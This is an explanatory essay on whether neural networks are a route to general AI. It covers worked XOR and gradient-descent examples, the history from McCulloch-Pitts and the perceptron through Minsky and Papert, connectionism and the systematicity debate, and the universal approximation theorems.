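# Are neural networks a route to general AI? Brain models, general function fitters and the limits of architecture

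## What a neural network is, and what is being asked of it

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to data. It consists of many small, similar calculations arranged in layers, and adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Neural networks recognize handwriting, play Go and predict the shapes of proteins, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks too. The idea dates from 1943, when it served as a model of nerve cells, which is where the name comes from.

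Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can. Some dismiss networks because they are poor copies of brains. Others trust them because brains are intelligent and are themselves networks. Still others think the resemblance to brains is irrelevant because a network can fit almost any function. On this view, if intelligent behavior amounts to a function from what a system has observed to what it does next, some network computes it.

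### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is built from units, each of which takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The usual activation function today is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) explains that the layers before the last are called "hidden" because the training data specify only what the last layer should produce. The architecture is the number of layers and units, the connections between them, and the operations those connections apply, all of which a designer fixes before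 training.

The same chapter works through the example of XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. No linear function, meaning one of the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c, can compute it. The values of a linear function at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its values at (0,1) and (1,0). For XOR, the first pair must add up to 0 and the second pair to 2. The linear function with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

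Two hidden units are enough to get it right:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h1 counts the inputs that are 1. The unit h2 stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case subtracting it twice cancels the count. This depends on the bend in the activation function. Without it, the second layer would take a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is another weighted sum, and the network would again be unable to compute XOR.

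### How training sets the weights

A person chose the weights in that table. In practice an algorithm has to find them, using a measure of how wrong the network currently is, called the loss. One example is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the move.

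Suppose every weight above is correct except v, the weight that multiplies h2 in the output, which is −1 instead of −2. The network still gets the first three rows right, but on the row (1,1) it outputs 2 + v = 1 instead of 0, so the loss is (2 + v)²/4 = 0.25. The slope of the loss with respect to v is (2 + v)/2, which is 0.5 here. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value of v is −1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −1.05. The output on that row falls to 0.95 and the loss to about 0.226. Each further step removes 5% of the remaining error, and after 100 steps v is about −1.994.

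That weight acts on the output directly. A weight in the hidden layer acts through the units that follow it, so backpropagation finds its slope by starting with the slope of the loss with respect to the output and multiplying it by the slopes along the path back to the weight. For example, when v was −1, the weight from x1 to h2 was 1. On the row (1,1), the slope of the loss with respect to the output was 0.5. Multiplying this by v, by the ReLU's slope of 1 and by the input, 1, gives −0.5, so a step on this weight alone raises it to 1.05. The output on (1,1) improves to 0.95, but h2 rises from zero to 0.05 on the row (1,0), which lowers a correct answer to 0.95 as well. Ordinary training changes every weight at once and constantly involves trade-offs like this one. *Feedforward Neural Networks* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) explains that backpropagation is practical because one pass forward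 through the layers and one pass back give the slopes for all the weights together.

The purpose of a low loss on the training data is generalization, which means correct performance on inputs that the training data did not contain. *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), describes the standard check of measuring the error again on data kept apart from training. XOR shows why a low training loss does not guarantee generalization. If the row (1,1) is left out of the training data, XOR, OR and the sum x1 + x2 all fit the other three rows perfectly, but on the missing row they give 0, 1 and 2. A learner's tendency to settle on one of these functions anyway is its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture and the training method.

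### Three ways of reading the same equations

The idea that a neural network models or imitates a brain comes from the history of the unit, not from these calculations. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) trace the unit's design to early theorists' intuition that a nerve cell categorizes complicated patterns of inputs by either firing or not firing. This is a crude description of real cells. Poole and Mackworth's *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a roundworm whose 302 neurons produce complex behavior that simple models of neurons cannot explain.

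The worm looks like a problem for anyone who expects to reach intelligence by copying neurons. It matters less to someone who thinks the important thing about the brain is its general method of learning, which a cruder machine might share. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this view with an older one from evolutionary psychology, in which the brain is a collection of specialized modules, and argues that the two lead to very different predictions about the likely route to AGI. If most of the brain's ability comes from learning, a simple algorithm with enough data and computing power might achieve a lot, but if it comes from modules that evolution built one by one, engineers may have to work out and build each of them.

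The cognitive reading treats a network as a theory of the mind, in which ideas are patterns of activity across units and knowledge is stored in the weights. Its critics have usually objected to how it handles structure. For example, a network that only activates "dog", "man" and "bite" together has not recorded who bit whom, which people do keep track of. This objection would be serious for a psychological theory even if the network were commercially successful, but a network can be useful without thinking as people do.

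On the mathematical reading, a network is a flexible function with adjustable parameters, whether or not it resembles a brain. Goodfellow and colleagues take this view and call feedforward networks "function approximation machines". Manning's *What is deep learning?*, a publisher's summary of a 2025 textbook chapter, describes them as "mathematical constructs, not biological brain models". The forum post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* drops the word "neural" and presents the subject as a curve-fitting technique. The roundworm objection doesn't apply to networks understood this way. But optimists also lose their best evidence, that one network, the human brain, is already generally intelligent. They can appeal instead to the generality of the mathematics, including theorems that networks can approximate practically any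 continuous function.

### Representing, finding and paying

How much that generality is worth depends on expressivity, learnability and resource requirements, which arguments about networks often confuse. Expressivity concerns which functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights. Learnability concerns whether training will find such a setting from a feasible amount of data and computation. Resource requirements are the numbers of units, examples and arithmetic operations needed.

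The table above shows that two hidden ReLUs can represent XOR, but training often fails to find weights that do so. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, trained such networks many times from random starting weights. With two hidden ReLUs, gradient descent learned XOR in only 23% of runs, and Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, in 28%. With seven hidden units, more than are needed to represent XOR, the rates rose to 89% and 97%.

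The failures occur because a ReLU's slope is zero on any input that makes its sum negative, so the error on that input does not change its weights. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, prove that this can stop a small network from learning an XOR-type problem. With probability at least 0.75, the random starting weights leave at least one of the four input points without a unit that could move its output in the right direction. Gradient descent then stops at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. When Świrszcz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions whose slope never reaches zero, gradient descent succeeded in 90% of runs with two hidden units and in all runs with three.

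Even successful training can take a long time. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, studied the smallest sigmoid network that can learn XOR, which has nine adjustable numbers. XOR's truth table has only four rows, yet at a learning rate of 0.1, training began to converge only after about 70,000 rounds of four examples each. Until then the loss hovered around 0.25, the same as answering 0.5 to every input, which is the best a straight-line fit can do. The Adam optimizer converged much faster. These are toy experiments, and the improvement with seven units is a reason not to read them as bad news for large networks. They do show that even in the simplest case, there is a gap between what a network can represent and what it learns in training.

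Size can be a worse problem than training time. A network with one hidden layer can reproduce any table of yes-or-no answers if it has one hidden unit for each row whose answer is yes. But a table for 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 rows, about 1.3 × 10^30, so for most such tables this network would be far too large to build. It also couldn't generalize to rows missing from its training data, because it only stores answers. Martins (2019), in the university lecture slides *Introduction*, says that a single hidden layer can represent any function, but cautions that the layer may be infeasibly large, training may fail to find the weights, and the result may not generalize.

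Proving that a network can express a function shows that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone can find them or pay for the computing needed. Proving that it can't is a stronger result, because no amount of training will help, but the proof applies only to one architecture used in one way. A network without a hidden layer can't learn XOR, for example, but adding two hidden units removes the obstacle. It is therefore always worth asking how small a change to the design would escape such a proof.

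### Transformers and language models

Most of the current debate concerns one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes it concisely. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An operation called attention scores how relevant each token is to every other and mixes information between them in proportion to those scores, so that "bank" is represented differently near "river" than near "deposit". Attention alternates with small ordinary networks, much like the one for XOR, that process each token separately. A large language model (LLM) is typically a very large transformer trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token from the ones before it, and then trained further to follow instructions and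 solve problems. One pass through a transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps, which limits what it can compute in that pass. Many current models therefore generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and use it as further input before answering.

### What would count as a route

"Neural networks are a route to general AI" can mean at least three things. On the strictest reading, the general intelligence would be a network alone, a single trained function that takes in a situation and produces the right response. On a looser reading, the network can also use tools and memory. Halverson describes an agent as a reasoning model in a loop that thinks, calls a tool such as a search engine or a program, observes the result and thinks again. On the loosest reading, a network is one component of a larger design that people have worked out by other means. One example is AlphaGo,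 the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) recounts how its network predicted which moves were worth considering and a separate tree-search procedure explored where they led.

An objection to networks in one of these senses may be weak against networks in another. Sublime, who thinks current networks are a poor basis for AGI, argues that a network's inputs and outputs are fixed after training, so it cannot connect itself to systems its designers never planned for. This is a fair point about a network on its own, but it is much weaker against an agent that outputs text, because text can be a command to almost any piece of software. Similarly, if a system succeeds by using a search engine and a notebook, people who predicted that networks alone would never be enough and people who bet on networks can both claim to have been right.

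The meaning of AGI is just as unsettled. Andrew Ng's lesson *Is there a path to AGI?* refers to a system "as intelligent as a typical human". Sublime acknowledges that there is no strict consensus but sets a much higher standard, an agent that would far surpass the most gifted human minds. Its expected traits include creativity, common sense and a lasting memory of problems it has already met. If a system in 2030 could do most desk jobs as well as an average employee but forgot each task once it was done, a forecast of "AGI by 2030" would arguably be correct by Ng's standard but plainly wrong by Sublime's.

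Uneven abilities make forecasts even harder to score. Halverson reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model found a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. A typical human could not do that, and it is hard to deny that the result meets Sublime's requirement of generating new ideas. But it is not evidence either way about memory or the ability to learn an unfamiliar job. Manning's summary describes today's systems as "cognitive automation" rather than general intelligence, and a reader who accepts that description could count the Erdős result as another example of automation. A forecast therefore has to be scored against the definition its author had in mind at the time. If the author gave none, the verdict depends partly on the scorer's definition.

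## 1943 to 1988: Networks as models of the brain and the mind

Neural networks began as a theory of how nerve cells could carry out reasoning. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, observed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false. This all-or-none firing is the first of their model's five assumptions. The second is that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses, the junctions where other neurons act on it, are active at about the same time. The other three are that the only significant delay is at the synapse, that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, and that the wiring never changes.

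Such a neuron is a logic gate. Suppose it needs two active synapses to fire. If inputs A and B each have two synapses on it, either one can make it fire, so it computes "A or B". If each has one synapse, both must be active, so it computes "A and B". If A has two synapses and B has an inhibitory one, the neuron fires when A is active and B is not. Three of these gates make XOR. One neuron computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and the third fires if either of them does. McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets without loops can compute any expression built from such operations and time delays, provided it is false when all its inputs are false. This condition is needed because neurons in the model can't fire without input.

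Their worked example is a sensory illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, while longer contact feels only cold. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but not two. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. Two intermediate neurons are enough to connect the receptors to these outputs.

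McCulloch and Pitts noted that a net with a tape, and the means to read it and act on it, can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. They also held that a full description of the net would give psychology everything it could hope to achieve. Their model was a theory of both the brain and the mind, because it treated the logic of neurons as the logic of thought. But the theorems concern what nets can compute, and a person still has to design each net. McCulloch and Pitts showed that loops of neurons can imitate synapses that change with experience, but they declined to offer this as an explanation of how learning actually happens.

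### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a brain model that learned. Rosenblatt (1958) used probability because he considered symbolic logic a poor language for networks with many random connections, where a researcher knows only the general organization. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark I perceptron, which Rosenblatt's group built. The machine filled a room and had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid called the retina, 512 association units and eight response units. Connections of fixed strength ran at random from the sensors to the association units, with up to 40 reaching each unit. Only the weights between the association units and the response units could change, and a motor set each one by turning a variable resistor.

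The training rule changes the weights only when a response unit gives the wrong answer for an image. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule raises every weight from an active association unit by a fixed amount. If it fires when it shouldn't, the rule lowers those weights by the same amount. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that if any setting of the adjustable weights classifies all the training images correctly, this rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This result is called the perceptron convergence theorem. Gradient descent in a network with hidden layers generally has no such guarantee. If no setting classifies all the images correctly, the perceptron rule keeps making corrections forever.

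Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford independently published a similar rule the same year. Their rule changes the weights in proportion to the error in the weighted sum, measured before the unit converts that sum into a yes or no. This makes it closer to modern gradient descent.

Generalization was a harder problem. The perceptron classified images by how much their active points overlapped, so training on a square at the left of the retina gave it no basis for recognizing the same square at the right, which activated none of the same sensors. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation, along with long training times, heavy dependence on a trainer, difficulty in separating a figure from its background, and the excessive number of association units that complicated scenes would require.

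The newspapers expected much more of the perceptron. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained that they had treated its first public announcement in 1958 with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Navy-designed "Frankenstein Monster". He wrote that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He meant it to help explain natural intelligence, and inventors were welcome to borrow any principles they found useful.

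Some of the optimism came from Rosenblatt himself rather than the press. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) quotes the January 1957 report in which he proposed building the machine. In it he forecast that such devices would ultimately form concepts, translate languages, collate military intelligence and solve problems by inductive logic. Neural networks now translate languages very well, so the forecast has proved more accurate than its critics would have expected. But he set no deadline, and the machine was weak evidence for the forecast because it confused position with shape.

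### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* analyzes machines with one layer of adjustable weights and no loops. Each association unit may compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs but may take input from only part of the retina. Without such a restriction, one association unit connected to the whole retina could compute the answer by itself, and there would be little to prove.

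The order of a perceptron is the largest number of retina points that feed any one of its association units. The order of a problem is the smallest order of any perceptron that solves it. Minsky and Papert looked for problems whose order stays fixed no matter how large the retina is, since only for those can a perceptron classify the whole image by combining local evidence.

Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active points is odd, is not one of them. With two points, it is the same as XOR. Parity on n points has order n, and the proof is short.

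Each point can be written as a variable that equals 1 if the point is active and 0 if not. Any yes-or-no function of k points is then a weighted sum of products, each containing at most k of the points. XOR, for example, is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. A perceptron of order k therefore outputs "odd" exactly when some weighted sum of such products is above zero.

Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity on n points. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are active, so the perceptron would still be right if its connections were shuffled in the same way. The weighted sum for each shuffle is therefore above zero for odd patterns and at or below zero for even ones, and so is the average over all shuffles. Averaging also gives every product of j points the same weight, b_j.

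Now only the number of active points, m, matters. A product equals 1 only when all its points are active. The number of ways to choose j points from the m active ones is C(m, j), so the average is

p(m) = b_0 + b_1·C(m, 1) + b_2·C(m, 2) + … + b_k·C(m, k)

Each C(m, j) is a polynomial of degree j in m, so p has degree at most k. But parity requires p(0) ≤ 0, p(1) > 0, p(2) ≤ 0 and so on, up to m = n. Subtracting a small enough constant from p makes any zero values negative and leaves the positive values positive. The result changes sign between every two neighboring whole numbers from 0 to n, so it has at least n roots and therefore degree at least n. So k must be at least n, which means some association unit must receive input from every point on the retina.

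For XOR, the polynomial is m − 2·C(m, 2), where m is the number of active inputs. It equals 0, 1 and 0 when m is 0, 1 and 2. The Mark I could not have learned parity across its whole 400-point retina, however long it was trained, because each association unit received at most 40 points. Larger units could compute parity, but they would need very large weights. If each unit computes one product, and the weighted sum must be at least 1 for odd patterns and at most 0 for even ones, then some weight must have a magnitude of at least 2^(n−1), where n is the number of points. For 400 points, that is about 10^120.

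The book's other famous result concerns connectedness, which means that all the active points belong to a single unbroken figure. The order of this problem also grows without limit, at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. A shorter proof works for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small patch of the retina. It uses a long figure whose two ends are too far apart for any unit to cover both. Each end has two versions. The figure is connected when exactly one end is in its second version, and broken when neither or both are.

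If the perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly, changing the left end must raise the weighted sum from zero or below to above zero, and so must changing the right end. No unit covers both ends, so the two increases add up. Changing both ends therefore raises the sum even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the resulting broken figure as connected. This is XOR again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs.

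Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program can tell whether a figure is connected by tracing it step by step, using very little memory. (Researchers still study how many layers a transformer needs to do this.) David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either, so a model of human perception shouldn't be expected to. Olazaran observes that defenders of networks tended to switch standards in this way. A machine's resemblance to the brain hardly mattered to them when it worked, but they could excuse its failures as human. Block's reply is fair if the perceptron is a model of vision, but it doesn't help someone who wants a general-purpose machine, because people who can't see parity at a glance can still work it out by counting.

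### Deeper networks

The theorems do not apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. For example, a tree of small XOR networks computes parity even though each unit has only two inputs. The first level combines the points in pairs, the second combines the results in pairs, and so on. For 400 points, this takes 399 XOR networks in nine levels.

Researchers in the 1960s understood that extra layers would add power, but they didn't have a good way to train them. A perceptron's units output either 0 or 1, so a small change to an early weight usually leaves the network's output unchanged and doesn't show which direction would improve it. Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on "Back-Propagating Error Correction Procedures", but neither his group nor its rivals found a rule for several layers that worked as dependably as the one for a single layer.

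Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension [to deeper networks] is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem. They were less guarded in a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, where they said they believed that a machine whose association units are themselves perceptrons "can do little more than can a low order perceptron".

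Parity is a counterexample to that belief, if the units may take input from the whole retina. Suppose the first unit fires when at least one point is active, the second when at least two are, and so on up to n, and the units have output weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If m points are active, the first m units fire, and the weighted sum is 1 when m is odd and 0 when it is even. So n simple units and a second layer solve a problem that no low-order perceptron can solve. This doesn't show that training would find those weights, and finding them was the real difficulty at the time.

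### Did the book end the funding?

When Olazaran interviewed the people involved in early neural network research, many of them on a research trip to the United States in 1989, they said the field had been in trouble years before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. The book still has a reputation for ending neural network research, which Minsky encouraged. He told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those".

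At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), funding for a network machine called Minos ran out in 1966. Charles Rosen recalled that the SRI group "never solved the problem of training more than one layer of weights", and Nils Nilsson dated the change of interest to 1965 or 1966. The group hired one of Minsky's former students and built Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols according to rules. Meanwhile, Widrow's group had found that its learning rule worked well for antennas and telephone systems, and moved into signal processing. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) also dates the first decline to around 1965.

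Rosenblatt stayed in the field but couldn't raise enough money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, could offer $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give projects hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, but it never gave Rosenblatt that much. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Marshall Yovits, who had earlier been responsible for Rosenblatt's funding, thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Military sponsors also began demanding practical results. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, which limited research to work with direct military relevance.

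Minsky and Papert still bear some responsibility. They had been making their arguments for years before publication, and the network researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the arguments had done damage by the mid-1960s. Papert later acknowledged that they were partly trying to stop money and effort from going into work they considered misleading. Everyone involved had a reputation to protect by 1989, so their explanations deserve some caution. The dates are harder to dispute, and the SRI and Stanford groups had left before 1969. The book therefore can't have driven them out, though it probably discouraged them and others from coming back.

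Cost was also an obstacle. Liu quotes Minsky's account of giving up on large random networks after building a small one in the early 1950s. He had concluded that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he couldn't afford. This obstacle, unlike the parity theorem, shrank as computers became cheaper.

### A theory of cognition

Networks returned to prominence in the mid-1980s, largely through psychology. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and the PDP Research Group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that presented networks as a theory of cognition. The movement behind this cognitive reading became known as connectionism. The volumes also popularized backpropagation. Smooth units replaced the perceptron's abrupt ones, so the slope of the error could be calculated for every weight in every layer and used to adjust it. Rumelhart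 and colleagues wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines "was misplaced".

One of the best-known models in the volumes learned the past tense of English verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on ten common verbs and then on 410 more. Partway through training, it began to put regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do when they say "goed". Connectionists took this as evidence that rule-like behavior doesn't require stored rules, because nobody had given the model a rule about adding "-ed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the timing of the errors was due to the sudden change in the training vocabulary, which children don't experience.

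The new approach spread quickly. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, quoted by Chauvet, wrote that recent meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had begun to look like "connectionist pep rallies". The networks were still tiny. Liu puts those of about 1985 at some 10,000 adjustable numbers and four layers. He also reports the computer scientist Peter Norvig's recollection that, when he was a graduate student in the 1980s, his group got a network to learn XOR and then something slightly harder. The network hadn't converged on their first real problem after running overnight and through another day, so they gave up. In an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, published in 1988, Minsky and Papert maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected networks trained by gradient descent to fail on large problems because of local minima, enormous weights and slow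 convergence. Today's language models show that this forecast was wrong, although the training problems were real.

### "John loves Mary"

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a different objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and a theory of the mind ought to explain why.

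Symbolic theories can explain why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the thought is a structure made from the parts "John", "loves" and "Mary", a mind that has those parts and can combine them can also build the reverse. A network might instead have one unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", and nothing in the connectionist theory rules this out. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that behaved systematically. But they thought it would do so by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbols would explain the behavior and the network would only be their implementation. Chauvet reports that they advised giving up the idea that networks were a reasonable basis for modeling cognition in general, and the idea that all learning is statistical inference by adjusting parameters.

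In Chauvet's account, Smolensky replied by dividing the mind into a part that consciously applies rules stated in language and an intuitive part that does not. Symbols and rules suit the conscious part, because people need them to communicate and check knowledge. The units of the intuitive part stand for features finer than any concept we have a word for, and the symbols of conscious thought emerge from their combined activity. On this view, networks do more than implement a symbolic system, and symbolic rules only approximately describe how networks behave.

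Smolensky also showed how a network can use the tensor product to record who loves whom. In a small example, John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Adding the lists for John and Mary gives (1, 1) whichever of them is the lover. To keep the two cases apart, Smolensky's method multiplies each number in a person's list by each number in the list for that person's role, then adds the results for the two people. "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). With longer lists, the same method spreads every person and role across many units, so no single unit stands for John.

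Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this only shows that a network can be systematic. They wanted a theory that explains why a mind must be systematic, and a network doesn't have to use tensor products. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later argued that symbolic theories fail the same test. A symbol system can have rules that permit "John loves Mary" and forbid "Mary loves John", so its systematicity also depends on which rules it contains. His argument seems right, and it weakens the case for symbols, but it doesn't show that networks explain systematicity any better or that training will produce it.

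### Testing systematicity by experiment

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the dispute experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands paired with sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by WALK. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier items, and varied which commands they held back for testing. The table gives approximate results for the best network on each test.

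| Training commands | Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The remaining 20% | Over 99% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 21% |
| "Turn left" by itself, plus commands without that phrase | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90% |
| "Jump" by itself, plus commands without that word | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1% |

A person who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean has no trouble with "jump twice". The networks almost never got such commands right, even though they had mastered the same constructions with other verbs. They did far better with "turn left", probably because the left-turn action also occurs in commands like "walk left", so they had already practiced using it in longer sequences during training.

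In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, Jacob Andreas (2020) raised the score by changing the training data while keeping the network's wiring the same. He generated extra examples by swapping phrases that appear in similar contexts, so that "jump" turned up in places where only other verbs had been. The same kind of recurrent network went from 0% to 87% on the "jump" test. The swapping procedure relies on the assumption that similar phrases are interchangeable, so some of the credit belongs to the person who chose it.

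Lake and Baroni went further in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up words and rules. The network received a few worked examples and then had to interpret new combinations, so memorizing a word's meaning in one puzzle didn't help in the next. On a test with invented words, 25 people gave the systematic answer about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well. Networks trained in the same style also scored over 99% on SCAN's "jump" test, but they still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in training.

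Some networks can produce longer answers, though. Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a language model 14 worked examples of breaking a command into smaller ones and translating them in turn. The model scored at least 99% on SCAN's length test, against 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. People supplied the procedure, and the model had already trained on a vast amount of text and code, so it didn't learn to handle longer commands from SCAN alone. But the result shows that a transformer can carry out the systematic procedure, including on longer commands, once it has a description of the steps.

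Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that a network architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity. The recurrent networks that scored close to zero on "jump" are good evidence for this. But similar networks passed after a change in their training, which is evidence against treating the argument as a limit on what networks can do. The failure on length is less clear-cut, since the 2023 training method didn't fix it and the later success depended on a procedure that people supplied. As a theory of the mind, connectionism still lacks an explanation of why human thought is so reliably systematic. Someone trying to build general AI doesn't need that explanation if training can produce systematicity outside small artificial languages.

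## 1989 to 1996: Theorems about what networks can represent and learn

Neural networks had largely separated from neuroscience by the late 1980s, according to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026). Networks with hidden layers were doing well in applications, but nobody had settled what they could compute in principle. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether the successes reflected a fundamental capability or were "merely flukes", the result of selective reporting and lucky choices of problem. It was still possible that hidden layers only slightly extended what a perceptron could compute.

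### The universal approximation theorem

In fact, one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, if the network may have as many hidden units as it needs and weights of any size. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for any continuous sigmoid σ, meaning a function that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very large ones. Let f be a continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let ε be any error above zero. Then there is a number of units N, with weights and biases, for which

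G(x) = a_1·σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_N·σ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x. Here x is the list of inputs, and w_j·x is the weighted sum that unit j computes.

Halverson sketches the reason for the simple case of one input. A sigmoid with a very large weight is almost a step from 0 to 1. A step up followed by an equal step down makes a bump, and a row of bumps of different heights can approximate any continuous curve. For example, ten bumps of equal width, each as high as x² at its midpoint, approximate x² between 0 and 1. The first bump is 0.0025 high and the last is 0.9025. The error is largest at x = 1, where it is just under 0.1. With 100 bumps, it falls to about 0.01.

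With several inputs, a bump has to be confined along all of them at once, which two hidden layers can do. For each input, a pair of steps in the first layer adds up to 1 if the input is in a chosen interval and 0 otherwise. The sum over all d inputs reaches d only when every input is in its interval, so a second-layer unit that fires when the sum exceeds d − 1/2 responds only inside a single box.

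Cybenko's proof that one layer is enough is less direct. Suppose that networks could not get close to some continuous function. By a standard theorem, there would then be a way to assign positive and negative weights to the points of the input space so that every sigmoid unit averages to zero. Very steep sigmoids pick out the points on one side of a flat boundary, so the weights on one side of every such boundary would have to cancel. Cybenko shows that this happens only if all the weights are zero, which contradicts the supposition.

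The choice of activation function turned out to matter very little. Hornik and colleagues allowed any non-decreasing function that goes from 0 to 1, including the perceptron's abrupt threshold, and Hornik (1991) allowed any continuous function that is bounded and not constant. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed that, under very mild assumptions, a network with one hidden layer is a universal approximator if and only if its activation function is not a polynomial. This result also covers the ReLU, which is unbounded.

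Polynomial activation functions fail because adding polynomials together never raises their degree. A single unit that squares its input can compute XOR, as (x1 − x2)², but a layer of such units can only produce quadratics, so no number of them can produce a curve with two peaks. The proof that non-polynomials work starts with two units that take one input x and have the same bias b, but have weights h and 0. The difference between their outputs, divided by h, approaches x times the slope of σ at b as h shrinks. Similar combinations of more units give multiples of x², x³ and so on, provided the matching derivative of σ isn't zero at b. Unless σ is a polynomial, some b always satisfies this condition. The network can therefore approximate any polynomial, and Karl Weierstrass had proved in the 19th century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function.

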